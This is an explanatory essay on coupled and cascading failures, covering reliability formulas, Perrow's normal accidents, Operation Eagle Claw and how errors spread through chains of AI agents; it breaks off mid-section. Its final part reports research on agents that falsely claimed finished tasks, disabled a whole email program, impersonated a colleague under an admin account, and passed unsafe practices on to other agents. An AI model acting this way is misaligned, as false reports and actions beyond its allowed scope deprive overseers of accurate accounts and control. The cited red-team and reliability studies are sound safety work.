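# Coupled failures in AI deployments that combine several systems and human handoffs under time pressure

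## How systems that work separately can fail together

A helicopter on a long flight may have to refuel partway from a tanker aircraft. If the tanker does not arrive, the helicopter cannot finish the flight, even if its engines and crew are working well. Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, depended on this kind of refueling.

Two parts of a system are dependent when the chance that one fails changes with the state of the other. A coupled failure is a failure of the whole system that arises from such dependence rather than from one part alone. It can happen even when every part meets its own standard, so testing the parts separately may give no warning of it. Reliability engineers distinguish cascades, in which one part's failure causes others to fail in turn, from common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several parts fail together.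 *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once. Mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to the engines without the O-rings, the small seals that keep the oil in. Having three engines protects an aircraft against the loss of one, but the same maintenance error affected all three.

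The same patterns arise where organisations use AI. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools. An overseer is a person who approves, corrects or takes over an AI system's work. When agents, tools and overseers pass work to one another against a deadline, the whole job may go wrong even if each does its own part acceptably.

### The arithmetic, and what it leaves out

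The reliability of a part is the probability that it does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Where every part must work for the whole to work, engineers speak of a series system and multiply the reliabilities:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A handbook from the US Navy's Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) traces this formula to the engineers of the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. It is sometimes called Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. If each step in a five-step process comes out right 95% of the time, the formula gives a success rate of 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for the whole process.

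Spares work the other way. If any one of several parts is enough, the system fails only when all of them fail, and USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter of the US Army Corps of Engineers, accordingly multiplies the chances of failure:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Suppose three checkers read the same document and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or one error in a thousand. This system needs only one checker to catch the error, while other systems need every part to work. Many real systems fall between these two cases and need some minimum number of identical parts to work, say six out of eight.

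Both formulas hold only if the parts fail independently. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, states this condition for the series model. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter in a reliability manual for defence systems, defines failures as dependent when their joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities.

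Multiplying the three checkers' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often they all fail together. If each still misses 10% of errors, but half of those misses have a shared cause, such as a badly scanned page that none of them can read, then that cause alone hides 5% of all errors from all three. Together they miss slightly more than 5%, about fifty times the 0.1% that multiplication gives. Testing any single checker would not reveal the problem, because it would still catch 90% of errors.

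PTC's *Product Rule*, a software vendor's reliability guide, notes that dependence makes a series system more reliable than the multiplication indicates and a redundant one less reliable. Two parts that must both work, each 90% reliable, give 81% if they are independent. With the same shared 5% condition, they give about 85%, because they sometimes fail together. The higher figure holds only if someone measured each part under its actual operating conditions, and a part that scores 95% on clean test inputs may do much worse on the output it receives from another part.

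### Four forms of dependence

*Dependent Failure Analysis* divides the causes of dependent failure into common component failures and supply failures. When the parts include people and agents, two more forms deserve separate treatment: errors that spread from one part to the next, and competition between parts for the same helper. A deadline makes all four worse by reducing the time margin, which is the time available before harm minus the time needed to notice, understand, decide and act. If harm is three minutes away and those four steps take two and a half, the margin is thirty seconds.

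The helicopter is an example of a supply dependency, in which one part needs something another provides, such as fuel, electricity, data or permission. The outcome then depends largely on the fallback, which is what a system does when the help or input it needs does not arrive. If there are hours to spare, the fallback can be to wait or find another supplier. Under a deadline, a late delivery is as bad as none, and the people in charge have to choose between stopping and carrying on without it. They choose better if they have an abort criterion, a condition fixed in advance under which the operation stops. Without one, they must decide when they have the most to lose by stopping.

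Parts can fail from a common cause without affecting one another. The engines of the L-1011, for example, did not damage one another. According to the defence manual, poor maintenance and testing, such as calibration errors, are among the most likely sources of dependent failure. The manual adds that dependent failures in software are less likely than others to be found when engineers first commission a system. Among AI systems, the common cause may be the model itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on similar models can have correlated weaknesses, so that one awkward input makes several of them fail. Time pressure makes this worse because separate checks take time to arrange, and a team in a hurry will run the second check with the same tool and data as the first. The deadline can even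 be the common cause, since it hurries everyone at once.

An error spreads when one part of a system passes on a wrong result and the next part works correctly from it. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent relies on that forecast, calculates the materials needed for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. With more time, somebody might have compared the figure with last year's sales. A deadline removes the time for that check and also brings forward steps that are hard to undo, such as orders to suppliers.

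Shared capacity is the easiest form of coupling to overlook because each request looks harmless. Suppose ten agents each need an answer from the same overseer once an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. On average, this takes up twenty minutes of the overseer's hour. But if one event prompts all ten to ask at the same moment, the last one waits eighteen minutes before the overseer looks at its question. An agent near the back of the queue with a three-minute limit effectively has no overseer, and an overseer who sees the queue growing will be tempted to read each case less carefully. In the Waymo blackout, many driverless taxis called on the same few remote staff at once.

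These forms can also overlap or lead to one another. A failed database is a supply problem for each agent that uses it and a common cause of failure for all of them. If their fallback is to ask a person, the failure also leads to a shortage of people to answer them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of such failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents because of how their parts fit together. He singled out two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the next before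 anyone can step in, because there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in the web essay *when accidents are normal*).

The danger comes from combining complexity with tight coupling. In a complex but loosely coupled system, operators may be confused for a while, but they have time to work things out. In a simple but tightly coupled system, events move fast but follow a path that people have foreseen and rehearsed. When a system has both properties, operators need time to understand what is happening and do not have it. Perrow called the result a system accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, classifies an accident as a system accident rather than a component failure accident if the designers did not anticipate how the failures would interact. By "normal," Perrow meant that the system's structure makes such accidents inevitable, not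 that they are frequent.

Perrow also thought that adding alarms and backups could backfire, because more parts can interact in more ways. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system that has both properties and whose accidents would be catastrophic.

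### The objections, and Sagan's reply

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick, began studying organisations that seemed likely to fail and had not. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that crews in these "high-reliability organizations" trained continuously, and that in an emergency decisions moved to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. On the carriers, a second crew member watched the first, and safety messages could travel over some twenty communication devices. If these organisations were complex and tightly coupled yet had very few accidents, then good organisation could prevent the accidents that Perrow had called inevitable.

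Roberts acknowledges that most of this research covers cases chosen because they are, or ought to be, reliable, which makes it hard to tell whether the practices produce the safety or merely accompany it. She also notes that the team studied units within larger organisations, and calls for more attention to organisations that "help other organizations fail or fail alongside them", which is the problem of coupled failure at a larger scale.

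Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, Dulac and their colleagues argue that the showcase organisations were never tightly coupled or interactively complex in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between controllers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. The Berkeley group went aboard carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. On this view, the good record of these organisations supports Perrow and offers little guidance to anyone who runs a system without that slack.

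The same paper criticizes Perrow almost as strongly. He was right that redundancy adds complexity, but it was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, put slack between its parts, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous action. They don't have to foresee every accident first. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship can sink. Dulac and colleagues add that both camps tie accidents too closely to broken parts. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals. The onboard software treated them as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and software both performed correctly, and a spare computer running the same program would have shut off the engines too.

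Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the optimistic view against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. In formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls behind a record that looked excellent from outside. In the abstract of *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons to expect more. Redundant safety devices in very complex organisations often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which the devices all fail in the same way. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. The people involved also have parochial interests that hinder learning from accidents and near-accidents.

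Sagan's evidence weakens any argument that infers safety from a clean record, and the Berkeley argument relies on clean records. It is less decisive on whether accidents are inevitable, because something did stop each near-accident. It also shows a limit of Leveson's remedies. Slack and interlocks help only if somebody knows where to put them, and an organisation that hides its close calls hides the best clues. Perrow's two questions still matter on all of these views. They are how well people can understand the interactions in a system and how much time they have when something goes wrong. Designers can do a good deal to increase that time, but a deadline makes this harder.

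### The parts of an AI deployment

Most present-day deployments are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. By itself, the model only produces output. In their guide, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia describe the software that turns such a model into an agent. This software gives the model access to tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. It also converts the model's output into actions, feeds the results back in, and stores earlier steps in a memory. The agent then runs in a loop in which it plans, acts, receives the result and plans again. The loop makes an agent more flexible than ordinary automation but harder to predict, since the same request can lead to different actions each time.

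Larger jobs often involve several agents. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits the job into smaller tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and combines their results. The specialised agents generally receive only part of the job, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, they cannot easily detect the mistake, which affects all of them. In other deployments, different departments set up their own agents, which exchange requests without a central orchestrator. Some systems have no agents in the strict sense and run language models through a fixed sequence of steps, but an error in one step can still affect later ones.

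Most of these arrangements include overseers, and all their parts are connected by handoffs, which transfer a task, with the information and authority it needs, from one agent or person to another. For example, when a company hires someone, a personnel agent reads the signed contract and passes the details to an IT agent, which opens accounts, and to a finance agent, which sets up the salary, while a manager approves access to sensitive files. The IT agent has a supply dependence because it can do nothing until it receives the job title. If the personnel agent copies the wrong grade, both the salary and the access rights will be wrong. If all three agents run on the same model, a badly worded contract may mislead all of them. If forty people start on the same Monday, one manager may have to approve access for all of them on Friday afternoon.

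Reid and colleagues conclude that an organisation cannot establish the safety of such a system by examining its agents one at a time. They study only deployments that a single organisation controls, where common rules should make coordination easiest, and they focus on interactions between agents. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) looks more closely at the people. It reviews research in fields from journalism to defence and maps the risks, but does not measure how common each one is. Two of these risks directly concern the handoff. Vague design can leave it unclear whether the person or the agent has the authority to decide, and people under pressure may accept an AI system's decision without really controlling it. An overseer who approves decisions this way will miss whatever the agent missed, so including that overseer in the formula for spares gives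 a far too optimistic answer.

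## Helicopters that depended on refuelling aircraft: Operation Eagle Claw, 1980

Operation Eagle Claw is an unusually well-documented coupled failure. Its planners had decided in advance how many helicopters they needed, the force fell one short, and two official accounts trace what happened to each aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the fuller account. It is often called the Holloway report, after Admiral James Holloway, who chaired the group of six senior officers that produced it. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* (1980) dates from less than two weeks after the mission and describes the flight in more detail.

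### One spare at each step

In November 1979 a group of Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took the people inside hostage. American planners chose a small, secret rescue by helicopter because the captors might kill the hostages before a larger, more visible force could reach them. But Tehran was too far from the sea for the helicopters to get there without refuelling. After considering other methods, including seizing an airfield, the planners decided to refuel them on the ground in the desert.

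Eight RH-53D helicopters, which the Navy normally used to clear mines, would fly nearly 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 kilometres) at night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to a site code-named Desert One. C-130 transport aircraft would bring the fuel and the rescue troops by another route. The helicopters would refuel, pick up the troops and reach a hiding place near Tehran before daylight. To get any closer to the embassy, the troops needed both the fuel from the C-130s and enough helicopters to carry them.

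According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, the planners decided in mid-January 1980 that they needed seven helicopters at launch, six at Desert One and five at the hiding place. They put eight on the carrier so that they could lose one at each stage. Under the abort criteria, the mission would end at Desert One if fewer than six helicopters were available there.

The mission also had little darkness to spare. By 1 May the night would last nine hours and sixteen minutes, counting from evening to morning twilight. The helicopters needed eight hours, and the planners wanted one more in reserve for all the helicopters to share, which left sixteen minutes. By 10 May warmer air would reduce the weight each helicopter could lift, so the same load would need more helicopters and more C-130s. The planners could therefore wait a few days for good weather, but not much longer.

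### Three helicopters lost

All eight took off shortly after 7:30 pm local time on 24 April. About two hours later, a cockpit light warned the crew of helicopter 6 that a rotor blade might be about to fail. The main beam, or spar, of each blade holds pressurised nitrogen, and a loss of pressure can mean the spar has cracked. The crew landed, found the same warning on the blade itself and abandoned the aircraft, as their normal procedures required. Helicopter 8, which had followed them down, took them aboard and continued alone.

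The review group later examined how dangerous that warning was. RH-53Ds had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without a cracked spar, and every blade that crews had sent in after such a warning was sound. The manufacturer had calculated that a spar would last about 27 hours at 120 knots after a crack began, and the Air Force allowed its own version of the helicopter to fly for up to five more hours after a warning, at 130 knots or less. The same warning had appeared in training, but nobody had researched it and briefed the crews. The group thought the pilots could have judged the risk better with these facts, but it did not conclude that helicopter 6 should have gone on. In the Department of Defense account, further flight was unacceptably dangerous.

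About an hour after helicopter 6 landed, the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust. The crews were navigating visually with night-vision goggles and soon lost sight of one another. One description compared the conditions to being "inside a bowl of dark milk". Some pilots suffered vertigo. They came out of the cloud and within an hour entered a larger, denser one. In all, they flew for about two hours without adequate visibility.

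In the second area, the motor of a cooling blower failed on helicopter 5. The electrical power supply it cooled then overheated and failed, and the crew lost their heading reference and several other instruments. They descended to about 75 feet and still could not see the ground. Mountains lay less than half an hour ahead. Every mile took them farther from the Nimitz, the only safe place to land, and they already doubted they had the fuel to get back. They turned back and reached the carrier with only minutes of fuel left.

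The third loss began before the helicopters reached the dust, when helicopter 2 developed a hydraulic leak roughly two hours after takeoff. The leak drained one of the two systems that power the flight controls and burned out its pump. The crew flew on, hoping to repair it at Desert One, but found there that they had no spare pump. Even with one, they could not have finished the repair in time to reach the hiding place before daylight. Six helicopters had reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, and five were fit to continue.

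The commanders on the ground agreed that five helicopters were too few and reported this by radio. President Carter agreed with the decision to abort.

Dust is only part of the explanation, because two of the three faults arose before the helicopters met it, and nothing in either account connects those two faults with each other. The dust reduced the number of helicopters by turning the third fault, which the crew might have managed in clear air, into a reason to turn back. It also reduced the time left by delaying every helicopter that did arrive. An 85-minute delay would have more than used up the planners' spare hour, although the night of 24 April was slightly longer than that of 1 May. The review group thought that even with six sound helicopters, the late start on the next leg could have jeopardised the mission and left the force in a worse position.

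### What the crews could not tell one another

The crew of helicopter 5 turned back when they were about 25 minutes from the edge of the dust and about 55 minutes from Desert One, where the sky was clear. Judging by their estimate of the distance to the mountains, they would have reached clear air at about the same time as high ground. The crew of the first C-130 knew about the dust and the weather at Desert One, but nobody told the crew of helicopter 5, and the helicopter's commander did not ask. He later told the reviewers that he would probably have continued if he had known.

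The helicopters flew under radio silence to avoid detection. Crews were to signal to one another with lights, which worked only while they could see one another. If they heard nothing on the radio, they were to assume that all was well and continue. However, a crew that had landed, turned back or lost its radio would be just as silent as a crew with no problems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report points out that under strict silence a crew might not even notice that its own radio had stopped working. It suggests short transmissions at intervals, with no reply expected, as a check.

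The flight leader's experience shows how little the crews could infer. He flew into the first dust cloud, turned back with helicopter 2 behind him, and landed. He expected the others to see him turn and do the same. When they did not appear, he could not tell whether they had gone on or had misread his turn as the start of a return to the carrier. He called the task force commander on a special radio that was hard to intercept and said he thought the mission could continue. The commander told him to carry on, but the other helicopters could not hear the conversation. After about twenty minutes on the ground, he took off again, now at the back of the formation.

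The crews also did not know how many helicopters remained. Eight had set out, and the mission needed six. By the time helicopter 5 turned back, helicopter 6 was on the ground in the desert and helicopter 2 had a fault that would keep it from going past Desert One, so the force had no spare. The commander of helicopter 5 had to judge whether his aircraft could safely continue, and he did not know that turning back would end the mission. The reviewers thought that knowing this might also have changed his decision. They added that his crew could have taken working equipment from helicopter 2 at Desert One.

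A crew that knows it is indispensable may take a risk that kills everyone on board, and helicopter 5 had lost instruments it needed in dust and near mountains. But its commander lacked information that others in the force already had, and the reviewers judged that the Nimitz could have broadcast it over secure radio with little risk to secrecy.

### The collision

After the abort, the force still needed fuel to fly the helicopters back to the Nimitz and the troops out on the C-130s. The C-130s had been on the ground for about two hours before the first helicopter arrived. They kept their engines running because the planners feared that a starter might fail and strand an aircraft, so they burned more fuel the later the helicopters were.

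The broken formation also disrupted refuelling. Helicopters had taken refuelling positions as they arrived, and three had drawn from the same C-130. One of them, helicopter 4, still needed more fuel to reach the carrier, but that C-130 could not supply it without endangering the plane's own return. A second C-130 had fuel to spare because only one of its assigned helicopters had arrived. Helicopter 3 had to move so that helicopter 4 could reach the second C-130. Helicopter 3 lifted off in a cloud of dust raised by its rotor, drifted, banked, and struck the C-130 beside it.

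Both aircraft caught fire. Eight men died, five in the C-130's cockpit and three in the back of the helicopter, and five others were injured. Ammunition began to explode, and fragments hit other helicopters. With fuel running low, the survivors abandoned the helicopters and flew out in the remaining C-130s.

This sequence comes from the Department of Defense account. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report identifies the helicopter that struck the C-130 as helicopter 4, not 3, but both accounts agree that one helicopter was moving so that another could refuel. They also agree that the force had already abandoned the rescue and that the eight men died during the withdrawal. The abort criterion had kept the force from going further, but its members were still in the desert at night, short of fuel and among aircraft with their engines running. In Perrow's terms, the withdrawal was tightly coupled.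 The late arrivals had used up the fuel that would have let helicopter 4 stay where it was.

Confusion on the ground made this work harder. The noise of 28 engines drowned out voices and radios. There was no marked command post, and some helicopter pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders or know whether those people had the authority. When the order came to leave the helicopters and board the C-130s, pilots had to ask who was giving it. The reviewers recommended armbands, a fixed command post and messengers, but thought none of these would have changed the outcome.

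### The arithmetic of six out of eight

The force needed at least six of its eight helicopters. If each helicopter arrives with probability p, and the arrivals are independent, the chance that exactly i of n arrive is

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i helicopters out of n. The chance that at least k arrive is the sum of these terms from i = k up to i = n.

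The probabilities here are illustrative, not estimates for the RH-53D. Suppose each helicopter has a 0.9 chance of arriving fit to continue. All eight then arrive fit 43.0% of the time, exactly seven 38.3% of the time, and exactly six 14.9% of the time. At least six therefore arrive fit 96.2% of the time, and the mission aborts for lack of helicopters on the other 3.8% of attempts.

Now suppose that the weather affects all the helicopters at once. On four nights in five the air is clear and each helicopter has a 0.95 chance of arriving. On the fifth it is dusty and the chance is 0.7. The average chance is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9, so each helicopter's long-run record would look the same as in the first fleet. But the risk of an abort, which happens when fewer than six of the eight arrive, rises from 3.8% to 9.4%.

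In the second fleet, each helicopter's result is evidence about the weather, and so about the other helicopters. If one helicopter fails to arrive, the chance that the night is dusty rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance that any other helicopter arrives falls from 90% to 80%. In the first fleet, the chance that any other helicopter arrives would stay at 90%.

The same sums can be done for a force of ten that still needs six:

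| Illustration: chance that fewer than six arrive | Eight launched | Ten launched |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.9 every night | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Clear night, 0.95 each | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| Dusty night, 0.7 each | 44.8% | 15.0% |
| One night in five dusty | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Adding two helicopters reduces the risk in every row, by a factor of about 23 if arrivals are independent and about three with the shared weather. A planner who assumed independence would therefore greatly overestimate how much the extra helicopters reduce the risk.

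About 95% of the abort risk for the eight-helicopter force comes from the dusty nights. If the commanders could recognise such a night beforehand and wait for a clear one, eight helicopters would face a risk of 0.6%, which is less than ten would face if they launched regardless of the weather. This assumes that the forecast is perfect and that waiting does no harm. The planners in April 1980 had no perfect forecast, and waiting would have made the mission harder because the nights were getting shorter and warmer.

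Any such model simplifies the real flight. It records only whether each helicopter arrived and ignores delays, which used up fuel and hours of darkness. It also treats the number of helicopters needed as fixed, although that number rose during planning as the rescue force grew.

### Eight helicopters or ten

The planners had begun with four helicopters, then raised the number to six, seven and finally eight. They settled on eight using the judgment of experienced helicopter pilots and a risk analysis of the whole RH-53D fleet's record from July 1978 to the end of 1979, which seemed to show that the risk was acceptable. They also wanted as few helicopters as possible, because a larger force would be easier to notice and more people would know about the operation. If the captors learned of the rescue beforehand, it would fail and the hostages might be lost. The Department of Defense account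 defends a "lean but adequate" force on these grounds.

Much of this case is reasonable, but its weak point is the use of fleet data. Breakdown records from general use give an average over many flights, while the mission was a single night on which all eight helicopters would fly the same route through the same air. Such averages cannot distinguish between the two fleets in the illustration above.

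All or most of the helicopters had other conditions in common. Maintenance crews had removed the sand screens from the engines to gain power. On the morning of the mission, the carrier's fire-protection system accidentally sprayed five of the eight helicopters with salt water and foam. Crews rinsed and tested them, and the department attributes none of the later failures to the spray or the missing screens. Still, the spray could have damaged all five at once, and the mission could go ahead only if it lost no more than two.

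The Joint Chiefs of Staff report concludes that a planner without constraints would probably have asked for at least ten helicopters under the task force's combat rules, eleven in the most likely case and up to twelve based on peacetime records. The Nimitz had room for a few more helicopters, and crews were available. The reviewers found nothing except secrecy to prevent the force from launching eleven and continuing past the halfway point to Desert One with ten. A government commentary in the State Department's published records says simply that ten helicopters were needed, without giving a range. It blames the confused organisation of the air operation and says that no truly competent air staff had examined the question.

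The fuel supply at Desert One would have been enough for at least ten helicopters only if the planners cut their contingency reserve. The extra helicopters would have protected the mission against breakdowns, but the smaller reserve would have left it less protected against delay. On the night, the helicopters were late, the C-130s burned fuel while they waited, and the force had trouble refuelling six. With ten helicopters and a smaller reserve, the mission might have had enough working helicopters to continue and then run into a worse fuel shortage. Adding spares to one part of a system can use up the margin in another, which an analysis of helicopter reliability alone would miss.

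A reserve can also be worth the extra resources it uses. The reviewers considered whether C-130s, which carried better navigation equipment, could have guided the helicopters from the coast to Desert One. The C-130s would have used more fuel on the way, but the helicopters would have been more likely to arrive together and on time, which would have shortened the wait on the ground. The reviewers thought that with guides, helicopter 5 would most likely have reached Desert One. The planners had not considered the idea. They expected clear weather, and the two types of aircraft normally fly at very different speeds.

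On balance the reviewers favoured a larger force, but they warned that it "could not itself guarantee success". Three of the eight helicopters dropped out. If a force of ten had lost the same proportion, about six would have been fit to continue, and a force of eleven would have kept about seven. One night is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, but this rough estimate supports the warning, since a force of ten would have had almost no helicopters to spare. The reviewers also judged the force's size knowing how the mission had turned out, and they acknowledged that the statistics might well have persuaded the planners that eight was the best compromise.

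### Secrecy as a common cause

Secrecy, which had kept the force small and its radios silent, also weakened several other safeguards. The planners had a team of Air Force weather forecasters, and since December 1979 the task force had had access to a survey of Iran that covered suspended dust. A table in the plan's weather annex gave the frequency of dust by place and month. But the forecasters did not talk to the pilots. An intelligence officer carried weather information between them, and the pilots said that nobody had told them about the dust. According to the Department of Defense account, forecasters could not have predicted the dust that night. This may well be correct, but it does not answer the reviewers' complaint, because a pilot who knows that such clouds occur on the route can prepare for one without knowing the date.

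As another safeguard, the planners could have sent a C-130 ahead of the helicopters to check the weather along their route. The reviewers calculated that this would have required no extra aircraft, fuel or crew. The planners had rejected a weather flight because one more aircraft overhead might attract attention. If the C-130 had reported bad weather, the commanders might have postponed the flight to another evening. Once the force was at Desert One, a later attempt was much less likely to remain secret, because soldiers there had stopped a bus, detained 44 Iranians and set fire to a fuel truck whose driver escaped.

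Accounts of the rehearsals differ. According to the Department of Defense, the force held four full-scale rehearsals with all its elements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report finds that the complete force never rehearsed the final plan, and that the last refuelling test, eleven days before the mission, used two C-130s and four helicopters. Both accounts could be accurate, because the task force commander did not settle on Desert One until early April, after the last major exercise. Earlier rehearsals could not have covered the crowding, noise and darkness of the full force at that site. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed the command problems. They also found that nobody independent had examined the plan and that, as far as they knew, no complete written version existed before the mission.

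These gaps all came from the rule that limited what each person knew, because it also limited the chances for anyone to notice how the parts of the operation would affect one another. The rule was a common cause of problems in the planning, as the dust was during the flight.

The planners could answer that the mission depended on surprise, and that secrecy held until after the aircraft had left Iran. The reviewers accepted much of this and were reluctant to call the standard too strict. They criticised the planners for applying it to nearly everything instead of deciding case by case who needed to know what. They believed that most of their proposals would have been safe under that approach. This is hard to test, because the operation is evidence that very strict secrecy can succeed, but doesn't show how far the planners could have relaxed it.

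### The rescue in Iran in April 2026

American forces faced a related problem in Iran 46 years later. On 3 April 2026, during the war that had begun in February, Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter, and its two crew members ejected. American forces recovered the pilot within hours and the second airman on 5 April. For the second rescue, they set up a temporary base on an abandoned agricultural airstrip in Isfahan province.

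According to the American account, two MC-130s, special-operations versions of the C-130, became stuck there. About a hundred troops reportedly had no immediate way out for about two hours, until replacement aircraft arrived and carried them and the airman out. The Americans destroyed the stuck transports to keep Iran from capturing them.

Iran disputes this. Its army claims that an officer hit one of the transports with a shoulder-fired missile, but no public evidence has confirmed this. A former head of its parliament's security commission said the Americans left under fire. Iranian officials have also suggested the rescue was a cover for an attempt to take enriched uranium.

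In either version, the troops depended on aircraft that could no longer leave, much as the force at Desert One had depended on helicopters that could not continue the mission. In 1980 the survivors' fallback was to leave on C-130s that were already at the site and running low on fuel. In 2026 help came from outside, in an operation that President Trump said involved 155 aircraft, including 48 tankers. The Americans could use so many because they were already openly at war over Iran. The 1980 planners wanted to enter the country unnoticed, and each additional aircraft made discovery more likely.

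## How one agent's error spreads to the next, and why a late correction can make it worse

At Desert One, the late helicopters delayed the C-130s. AI agents communicate mostly through text, and a wrong statement in that text can start a cascade of errors.

### One wrong statement in a chain of agents

In a hypothetical company, four agents build and run software. The first writes the requirements, the second designs the system, the third writes and runs the code, and the fourth reviews the result. The first agent finds an old notice about moving the customer records to a new database and writes in the requirements that the records have moved, although the company had cancelled the move.

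The design agent receives the requirements as part of its instructions and plans everything around the new database. The coding agent connects to that database, finds it nearly empty, and runs a tool that fills it from last year's backup. The company now has two sets of customer records that disagree. The review agent compares the code with the design and the requirements, finds that they match, and approves the work. One of the agents then saves a note in the team's long-term memory that the customer records are in the new database. Next month's agents will start from that note without seeing the old notice.

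Correcting the error becomes harder at each stage. At first, someone can fix it by deleting one sentence. Once the design exists, someone has to rewrite a plan. After the tool has run, they have to reconcile two databases, and after the note is in memory, they have to find every job that read it.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim without mentioning it. It includes the second case because the design and the code may never repeat the wrong sentence, so a search for that sentence would miss much of the spread.

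*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a single agent went wrong in a similar way. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

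Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the name back. Wang and colleagues argue that other remedies from ordinary computing also work poorly for agents. Conventional software can safely repeat a request by giving it a number, so the receiver ignores duplicates. An agent words the request anew each time, so the receiver may not recognise the second version as a repeat. An integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered a stored note, but the note may have been false from the start.

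A false report of success is an especially damaging error because it removes the reason to check. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week live test of six agents with email accounts, a shared chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed otherwise. In a dispute over confidential information, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email program without reliably checking that the information was gone.

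The agents could also edit their own instruction files, which the software reloaded at every turn, so a mistaken rule in one could affect everything that agent did afterwards. Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Their eleven main cases show that such failures can happen with real tools and lasting memory, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose representative ones to describe. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help with forged emails.

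### What the step-by-step sums leave out

If a job has ten steps and each comes out right 95% of the time, the product rule gives a success rate of 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. If a check after every step repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. For a twenty-step job, the checks raise the success rate from 35.8% to 81.8%.

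These calculations assume that errors are never repaired. In practice, a later step may expose an error and give an agent a chance to go back and fix it. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error while the work is sound, and that once the work is wrong, each later step has a 50% chance of correcting it. The chance that the work is wrong soon settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, so the success rate is about 91% whether the job has ten steps or a hundred. Without recovery, the product rule gives a success rate of 0.6% for a hundred steps.

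The calculations also assume that the check works equally well on every error, so they can be too optimistic when errors are stored. Suppose half the errors come from a note in shared memory, and the checker reads the same note and accepts all of them. If it still repairs 80% of the other half, the chance of an unrepaired error is 3% per step, and the ten-step success rate is 73.7% instead of 90.4%. The note can also spoil later jobs until somebody removes it, which a success rate for a single job does not capture.

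Which correction matters more depends on how often agents notice and repair their errors, and on how often they build on them instead.

### Where errors enter the runs that fail

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs, mostly question answering, came from two public collections. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

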